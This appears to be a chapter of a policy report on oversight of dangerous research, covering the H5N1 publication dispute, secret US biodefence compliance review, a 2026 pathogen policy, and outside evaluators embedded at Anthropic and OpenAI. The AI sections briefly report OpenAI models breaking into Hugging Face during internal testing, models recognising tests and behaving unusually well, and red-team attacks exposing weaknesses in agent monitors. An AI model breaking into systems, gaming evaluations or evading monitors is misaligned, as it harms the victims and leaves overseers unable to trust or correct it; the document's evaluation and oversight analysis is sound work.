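The US health department then asked the board to review the papers again, and the members met on March 29 and 30, according to the board's statement (NSABB (2012)). The government issued a new policy on overseeing dual-use research on the first day, as NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* shows. The members took the policy into account, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012). They also heard from flu experts and received a security briefing. The meeting was closed to the public, and NIH's list of the board's meetings omits it.

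The members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* reports that the NIH director, Francis Collins, announced on April 20 that he and the health secretary agreed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* could not publish Fouchier's until June, because the Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending the final version abroad. Dutch officials therefore had the legal power to stop him from sending it, which the American board did not.

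### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, a board member and epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, had voted for publishing Kawaoka's paper but against publishing Fouchier's in full. On April 12 he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government. He wrote that NIH staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", and that members had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits. The news service of CIDRAP, the research centre that Osterholm directs, reported both criticisms in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. He also called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless", 660 CityNews (2012) reported after the letter leaked.

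Patterson replied on April 25, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Responds To Criticism Over Handling Of Controversial Bird Flu Studies* (2012). She denied that NIH had wanted a particular result. She wrote that the extra flu experts were there to present data from the WHO meeting, and that the board's task was to judge the revised papers, not the originals. She added that her staff had sent the draft agenda to all members on March 21 and could find no comments on it from Osterholm (CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*).

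Patterson had a fair point about the agenda, since members could have raised problems with it a week before the meeting. But they could not easily tell from a draft agenda how balanced the speakers would be or how much the security briefing would leave out. Six members voted against full publication of Fouchier's paper, so the agenda did not stop people from disagreeing. No one can know how the other 12 would have voted after hearing different speakers. Outsiders cannot settle the argument about the briefing because its contents are not public.

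NIH had too many roles in this case. It had paid for part of the research, it supplied the board's staff and agenda, and its director helped decide whether to accept the board's advice. The American Physical Society had written the charter for its own directed-energy study, but the biosecurity board depended on NIH, whose grants were under discussion. Patterson also answered Osterholm's letter five days after officials had accepted the board's advice, too late to affect the decision.

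After one more meeting in 2012, the board did not meet again until October 2014. In July 2014 officials ended the service of 11 of its longest-serving members. Three months later the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new abilities such as spreading more easily, and asked the reshaped board for advice on that research. A health secretary who dislikes the board's advice can wait for members' terms to end and appoint different people.

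### The biodefence projects revealed in 2001

The ferret experiments caused a public argument because the scientists wanted to publish them, but biodefence agencies sometimes do work they never intend to publish. On September 4, 2001, The New York Times revealed three such projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. Pentagon specialists had assembled a small germ-production plant from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The third project involved a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Soviet scientists were believed to have made. The Defense Department re-created it, according to *The Secretive Fight Against Bioterror* (2006), a newspaper investigation reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch.

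The United States helped write the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspectors to enforce the ban. Six weeks before the Times report, the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have added international visits to members' laboratories.

Officials said the projects were legal because their purpose was defensive. Critics answered that a defensive purpose was not enough under the treaty. Its first article forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It separately forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. David Fidler, a law professor at Indiana University, argued that a test of defensive intent "does not reflect what the treaty actually says". He said a government must be able to justify what it makes and how much, whatever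 it plans to do with it.

The main difficulty is deciding when defence requires copying a weapon. *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) describes a February 2008 meeting in Washington where experts and officials from five countries discussed this. One proposal would have barred creating a new germ to assess a threat without credible evidence that someone had already made it. The anthrax project would probably have passed this test, because officials had reason to think the Soviet strain existed. But other participants pointed out that the rule would also forbid ordinary medical research, in which civilian health agencies routinely create new disease-causing agents. Some also wanted to consider quantity and physical form, since a few grams might be justifiable when tens of kilograms were not.

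The argument soon turned to a new laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center. The Department of Homeland Security planned it after the anthrax attacks of 2001 to find out what a bioterrorist could do. Penrose Albright, a former senior official of the department, told the investigation that the laboratory would in effect make biowarfare germs to study them. The department intended to run all 160,000 square feet of the building under the rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

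The laboratory's scientific director, Bernard Courtney, said he had to protect results that exposed weaknesses in the country's defences. He promised to study only threats for which there was credible information. This promise resembles the rule proposed in 2008, but outsiders cannot check whether secret information is credible. Officials rejected calls for independent observers. Courtney instead offered to bring in three or four cleared scientists at a time to review certain controversial experiments. It is unclear how often the laboratory did this, or what those scientists concluded.

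### Homeland Security's compliance group

Homeland Security set up a formal internal check in 2005, under which its Compliance Review Group must approve every biological project the department pays for, normally before work starts. The Defense Department's system was looser when officials described it in 2008. Each part of that department certified its own compliance, and a project went ahead unless someone stopped it.

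No outsider sat on the Homeland Security group, according to accounts officials gave in 2008 and 2009. Its members were the deputy secretary, the general counsel, and the department's heads of science and policy, usually joined by its intelligence and health chiefs. Brandt Pasco, the department lawyer who ran the compliance office, listed them for a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *The Role of the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate*, called the process "objective and independent". But the science chief, whose directorate ran the research, was also responsible for bringing doubtful projects to the group, and Pasco's own job was to give that directorate legal support.

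The review was thorough on paper. Researchers filled in a checklist and described their projects, and Pasco's office of 14 staff, including microbiologists and safety experts, sorted each one into one of three categories. The group read summaries of projects that raised no concern and received a briefing on those that might look like a treaty problem. For the most sensitive category, the researcher or programme manager also had to appear before the group, and every member had to sign the decision.

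The sorting relied partly on the work of outsiders. The biosecurity board had published a list of seven kinds of "experiments of concern", and any project involving one of them went automatically into the most sensitive category. The list was public, unlike the classified benchmarks for frontier AI models, so the board's members could affect how closely officials examined a secret project without seeing it.

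By the time Pasco testified, the group had approved 368 projects that raised no concern, 18 in the middle category and 22 in the most sensitive one. He did not say how many it had rejected or changed. As of February 2008, the members had never disagreed strongly enough to send a case to the secretary. This could mean that staff fixed problems early, or that senior officials in the same department seldom challenge one another. The office had twice ordered laboratories to stop work, both times for breaching laboratory regulations rather than the treaty.

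The group stored its decisions in an internal database, and neither Pasco nor the 2008 account mentioned any regular public report. The approval figures are public because a Senate subcommittee held a hearing. The office was still responsible for treaty compliance in 2019, according to O'Donnell (2019), in *DHS CAPO-Federal Select Agent Program Joint Inspection Overview*. Its staff also joined inspectors from the health and agriculture departments on visits to laboratories that handle dangerous germs. But those visits covered safety and security rules, and the compliance office wrote no inspection report of its own.

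The intelligence agencies were further behind. In February 2008, more than six years after the CIA's bomb project became public, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was still designing a common compliance review for the agencies' biological research, most of which was or would be classified.

### Do governments need outside witnesses?

Other countries had already let outsiders into this kind of review. The report of the 2008 meeting allows a rough comparison:

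| Programme | Yearly funding | Outsiders in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, defence science agency | A$2.65 million | One senior academic on an advisory committee |
| Canada, defence research agency | C$7.1–9 million | Three non-government experts with clearances |
| Germany, military medical office | €11.4 million | Civilian scientists and foreign nationals on a scientific council |
| United Kingdom, Ministry of Defence | £55.4 million | No formal review process |
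| United States, Homeland Security | $136 million | None |
| United States, Defense Department | $913 million | None |

Canada went furthest in showing secret work to outsiders. A 1988 review of its chemical and biological defence programme called for an "arms-length mechanism" to make sure the work stayed defensive. The resulting committee received a briefing on every project, including classified ones. Its three members inspected laboratories and stocks, and could talk to researchers in private, away from their workplace. They published an annual report on the unclassified part of the programme. Defence officials chose the chair from among the members, but the chair chose new members from nominees of scientific societies.

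Defenders of internal review at the 2008 meeting argued that respect for the treaty was part of the culture of government agencies, so colleagues would notice a violation and report it. Officials in different departments also talked to one another informally. Adding formal reviewers from other agencies, let alone from outside government, would cause delay and take up scarce staff time. Each extra reader also adds to the risk of a leak.

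Other participants replied that agencies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own projects, and that informal contacts had not always led to enough scrutiny. Some proposed a compromise in which reviewers from other agencies would see only the projects closest to the limit of what is permitted. Homeland Security's figures suggest this would be a small job, since only 40 of its 408 approved projects fell into the two more sensitive categories. A few cleared scientists could read all 40. Canada's programme was much smaller than the American ones, but such a panel would not need to review every project.

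Gerald Epstein, a former White House adviser, thought the plan for a wholly secret laboratory went too far. He told Congress in 2007 that classified work made up a much smaller share of American biodefence than many people assumed, though he expected it to be among the most controversial parts (Aftergood, 2007, *Evaluating Classified Biodefense Research*).

Internal lawyers and scientists may well be able to keep a programme legal, but they are much less able to convince anyone else that it is. The Soviet Union signed the bioweapons treaty in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, partly under the cover of civilian research. A foreign government that sees a closed American laboratory testing germs in aerosol form has to consider that history. Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control specialist at the University of Maryland, said that if other countries did such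 research, "we would view it as an infringement of the bioweapons treaty". If other countries respond with secret laboratories of their own, a defensive programme can increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

American outsiders may not reassure foreign governments. A professor with a US clearance, bound by US secrecy law, can tell Beijing or Moscow little more than that everything seemed to be in order. Foreign witnesses would be more convincing but are the hardest to admit. In the early 1990s the United States, Britain and Russia let each other's experts visit some biological sites, but the visits stopped after a few years because the governments could not agree on access to military laboratories. Germany avoided much of the problem by having no classified military biodefence research, which was possible partly because it had only 15 to 20 projects a year.

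The better argument for a cleared panel is therefore domestic. The panel could tell Congress and the public whether officials were interpreting the treaty too loosely, as Canada's committee could in principle do. Its members would also be more willing than a deputy secretary to say that a legal experiment was a bad idea.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

Since 2025 the US government has relied less on advice about dangerous biology research and more on bans. President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 5, 2025 suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and called for a new policy within 120 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and replaced the 2024 rules and the earlier ones they had built on.

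The policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct germ. Scientists could no longer get federal money to reconstruct the 1918 virus, work that the biosecurity board unanimously supported publishing in 2005.

Projects that might come close to the ban need a review by a new "independent third-party review body". The funding agencies were to set up a single body within 90 days, by October 18, but it is unclear whether they did. Its members will be "officials and subject matter experts", so most of them need not be outsiders. The policy does not specify who selects them, how long they serve or who can dismiss them. Unlike Homeland Security's compliance group, the body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest,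 and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might harm national security. The policy does not expressly require it to make the names public.

The new body can only make recommendations, normally within 90 days of receiving the documents, and the funding agency can reject them without publicly explaining why. An agency can ask for a review in 30 days or less if its head considers the project critical to national security and its benefits greater than its risks, but it must first consult the president's science and national security advisers. The policy does not expressly exempt classified research, so the new body might become the first group with outside experts to routinely review secret American biodefence proposals, though it would have the least time for some of the most sensitive ones. The policy also gives intelligence and defence agencies a chance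 to share information with the reviewers, but does not specify whether the reviewers will need clearances to receive it.

Even some scientists who want tighter rules worry that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) includes two of their reactions. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of risky experiments, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

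The report also says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Under the policy, the suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body, so any delay in appointing reviewers prolongs it. By contrast, surveillance could continue when dismissals left the privacy board with too few members to act.

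### What is left of the biosecurity board

The 2026 policy gives the biosecurity board no role. A federal statute requires the health secretary to maintain the board (Counsel Stack's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*), so officials cannot simply abolish it, but they can leave it with little to do. In September 2026, NIH's page for the board listed five voting members out of a possible 25, and 11 non-voting officials. The most recent meeting on the page was in November 2024. The charter shown there was due to expire in April 2026, and it is unclear whether the government renewed it.

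With five members, the board could still hold a valid vote, because a quorum is a majority of the voting members actually appointed, in this case three. However, the members cannot call a meeting themselves, because only the NIH employee assigned to the board can call or approve one.

The previous administration asked the board to advise on AI and other computer models that could help someone design a dangerous germ, and the board's page still describes this task. The members were to recommend how to test such models, limit their misuse, and decide when developers should offer structured access instead of releasing a model to everyone. The request was based on the 2024 rules, which no longer apply. The new policy does not ban purely computational research unless it involves a foreign person or organisation on a government list of concerns. It has the White House science office convene officials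 from different agencies to monitor AI in biology, but does not require them to consult outside experts or publish their findings.

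## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The previous US administration wanted the biosecurity board's advice on when AI developers should offer structured access to a model. In practice, the developers have decided this themselves, choosing a few outside evaluators and agreeing on terms with each. Evaluators used to work mostly from their own offices, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some of them desks, company computers and access to internal systems, with limits on what they may publish.

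### From queries to a desk in the building

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed structured access in 2022 as a middle course between releasing a model for anyone to download and keeping it entirely private. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, explains why the kind of access matters. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model queries and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers the code, data and documents behind it. Companies have since gone further and brought auditors on site.

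An evaluator who can only query a finished model can prove that it has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. Failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because someone else might find a better prompt, or the model might have recognised the test and behaved unusually well. Such tests can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem that led to the break-in, which arose much earlier in development (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026).

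Deeper tools and unreleased versions help with both difficulties. Evaluators may read a model's raw reasoning, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, or compare versions saved during training to see when a behaviour appeared. In the technical document it published with GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers had not examined the final version or retrained the model themselves, and would need to do both before they could reliably judge its most dangerous abilities.

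Internal documents and interviews let outsiders examine a company's reasoning as well as its models. In October 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging work. Anthropic shared the unredacted argument, a draft critique by its own staff and sample test data, and answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR asked, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

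An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed six significant problems, and the final version listed three. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier ones in its published report. After METR recommended it, Anthropic also published more about how the two models differed. Most secret reviews leave a much weaker record of influence. But Anthropic chose the argument that METR tested and most of the evidence METR used to test it.

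An evaluator inside the company can look for evidence that nobody thought to offer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, later did the same at OpenAI with similar results, according to METR's *Updates*. A description of the monitoring would probably not have revealed these weaknesses, because its writers did not know about them.

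### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. In it, he proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He wrote that Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did. As a precedent, he cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage.

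Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day, after details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed many people in the field. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Anthropic describes it, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much looser promise than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it by hiring a firm to test one finished model. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its programme in November, it presented it as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

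### The terms at the two companies

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

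Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025, which raises doubt about whether it meets that standard.

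OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" on November 16 and gave each a separate subject (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside a model as it works.

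Apollo and Transluce each published an account of their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The main differences between the two companies' arrangements are these:

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six METR staff to assess risk | A set subject for each assessor, with access to match |
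| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Apollo Research: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December. METR's first phase covers one training run |
| Payment | METR takes none but gets free use of models | METR and Transluce take none. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
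| Publication delay | METR published its November assessment a week after its work there ended | OpenAI sees reports before release and can ask for a delay |
| Staff interviews | METR held about 15 for its November assessment | Apollo Research needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, before publishing what staff said |
| Disputes | Anthropic decides on redactions, and METR can disclose that it made them | Transluce can appeal to executives and then to a board committee |
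| Who can end it | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilots are temporary, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

OpenAI's terms are narrower but in some ways more carefully written. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the power to delay a model's release, but the terms that Transluce lists do not oblige the committee to reply to the findings.

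Within its narrow subject at OpenAI, METR can also set its own priorities, examine versions of the model saved during the run, and search for failures that the company's tests missed.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. The AI blogger Mowshowitz thought the arrangement resembled contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own.

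### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important product of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of the change came from using AI to do the research. If AI can speed up the development of its successors, outsiders may have much less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond to it.

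METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They began a month before Amodei's pledge, so the report is only partly a test of the access Anthropic announced in October.

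METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This would mean the company had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

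When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less finely tuned to standard tests than its rivals'. Readers cannot easily tell which explanation is right, though the answer affects how much the headline figure should worry people.

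METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

The access also exposed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but METR suggested that "roughly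 two" would have told readers more, a correction that no one could have made from the public report alone.

In a companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

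The assessment had no clear effect at Anthropic. The company said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but Amodei had called for a slower pace two months before they came out. NPR reported that the findings prompted calls for new regulation. The finding may also have been partly welcome to Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and some investors would see faster progress as good news.

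### What readers can learn from a redaction notice

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

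Because of this notice, readers know to treat METR's estimate as expert testimony. They cannot reconstruct the argument from the published evidence, and they cannot know whether the hidden evidence would make them more or less worried. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to read it. Another group of experts might therefore reach a different answer from the same material.

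If evaluators have the right to disclose redactions and normally disclose important ones, readers can also be fairly confident that a report without a notice has no important redactions. If the company can forbid such notices, readers can't infer anything from the absence of one.

Anthropic's earlier redactions were much smaller. In the 2025 sabotage review, the company asked METR to judge publicly whether its redactions were justified, and METR found that they struck a reasonable balance. In March 2026 Anthropic made five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought that disclosing any of these passages would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. The subject of the November assessment partly explains the change, since a company's research methods and speed are among its most valuable trade secrets. But this is also the information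 outsiders most need if AI is speeding up its own development. As that happens, the commercial reasons for secrecy and the public reasons for disclosure will probably both get stronger.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Scientists would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could check its judgement on difficult questions and form their own views. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gave three reasons for publishing. Competing companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish. Scientists outside the industry can't help to set standards if they know far less than those inside it. Published evidence also helps people tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

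Cotra accepted that trade secrets would prevent full openness. By Cotra's third test, the November report still falls well short, because it gives outsiders relatively little with which to judge METR's own work, even though METR shares Cotra's aim and faced no veto.

A committee of the British House of Commons tried to see the missing evidence. On November 27, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence by December 11 and arguing that a reason for not publishing something is not a reason to withhold it from legislators who would keep it confidential.

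Byrne's argument is hard to answer in principle, because Anthropic has already shown the material to METR, a private group that is not accountable to voters. Anthropic could reply that METR has experience protecting such secrets and that a committee of politicians and their staff might leak them. It could address that worry by letting a few members read the report in a secure room or choose a specialist to read it for them. A Commons committee can formally demand documents but has little practical means of punishing a company that refuses.

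### Withheld evidence that lowered METR's confidence

METR had published another, much lighter review of Anthropic's August report on October 20. It covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against human intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of the report, without employee-like access. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms, so the company could still veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to the company's comments.

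METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know how the omitted examples affected METR's judgment, but not what they contained. This is more useful than only being told that material was redacted, and it revealed little to competitors. It is also better evidence of METR's independence than the November report, because Anthropic could have vetoed this clearly unwelcome finding but allowed it, though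 outsiders can't tell whether it would have allowed a harsher one.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered the question in the title of the September essay with a flat no, saying that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and had only such authority as the company could revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that many METR staff would have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if they were held to the standards for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

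METR's record of criticism is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to the companies it reviews. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to automate research in a dangerous way. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too vague to show much. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. The October review was even more critical. But criticism doesn't rule out the influence of social ties, which may affect the questions a reviewer thinks to ask more than the answers.

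METR also depends less on AI companies for money than a commercial auditor would, because it is funded by donations. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it relies on the companies for access and free use of models, so it would have much less to study if Anthropic stopped cooperating.

Stricter rules on friendships and past employment would reassure the public, but they would exclude many of the few qualified people, as with the cryptographers and weapons physicists. Companies could reduce the problem by admitting several groups with different backgrounds and letting them examine the same evidence. OpenAI has admitted four groups but given most of them separate subjects, so they will rarely check one another's conclusions.

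More staff would resolve the second complaint, but the third is the hardest to address. METR can disclose a redaction, refuse to sign a misleading report or object publicly if Anthropic ends its access. A public objection would embarrass Anthropic, which has promised openness, but it would not restore METR's access. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which do not remove this weakness.

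### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's critics mainly object that it broke Altman's promise. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Evaluators who can read those messages might find concerns that staff never put in a formal document.

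Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint about a manager is therefore unlikely to take it to Apollo.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is sensible because an employee's casual remark may be wrong, and a company should not have to answer for it as if it were an official statement. But it lets OpenAI decide which remarks Apollo can publish when Apollo can't verify them itself. Apollo can announce that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so refusing has some downside for the company.

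The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but may write publicly only about released ones. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, and Apollo argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Transluce could therefore find a serious problem in an internal model but be allowed to report it only within OpenAI. The board's committee would get the unredacted findings, which is a safeguard if its members press the company, but the public could not tell whether they had.

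OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Starting with short pilots is reasonable when neither side knows what will go wrong. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible groups, but insisted that this did not meet Altman's commitment. A fair test of OpenAI's intentions will be whether the 2027 assessment includes unscheduled conversations with staff and publication about internal models.

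OpenAI has also dismissed researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, an accusation they dispute. A company cannot let every employee decide which secrets to hand over, even to a trustworthy recipient. But whoever is right, an employee who notices a problem now has reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who report suspected violations to officials or lawyers, but not people who report them to a non-profit evaluator.

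The companies could fix much of this by promising in contracts not to punish employees who give embedded evaluators information relevant to safety, since the evaluators have already agreed to protect company secrets. The companies would keep control over publication, and evaluators would hear from employees nobody had selected to speak with them.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors describes the working arrangement well. American regulators have long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal files, attend meetings and get to know the staff. These examiners learn things that a bank would not put in its public accounts, just as METR's staff learn things that an AI company would not publish.

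Unlike outside evaluators at AI companies, bank examiners have legal power over the institutions they inspect. A bank cannot refuse to admit federal examiners or ask for friendlier ones. Examiners of national banks may inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and deliberately obstructing an examination is a crime. If regulators find unsafe practices, they can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. The European Union has given its panel of independent experts some legal powers, but evaluators work inside American companies by invitation, as do the US government's own testers.

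The law also restricts the loans examiners may take from banks they examine, and makes some senior examiners wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they examined. OpenAI borrows from this approach in its protocols, which include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", but the company itself enforces them on the people who are supposed to be examining it.

METR has one advantage over the examiners in that it can speak to the public. A bank's examination report is confidential, and even the bank normally may not publish its rating. This secrecy helps prevent panic among depositors, but it also hides failures of supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve admitted in a review the following month that its supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. If the public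 had known about the findings, depositors might have fled sooner, but the supervisors would also have had to explain why they were waiting.

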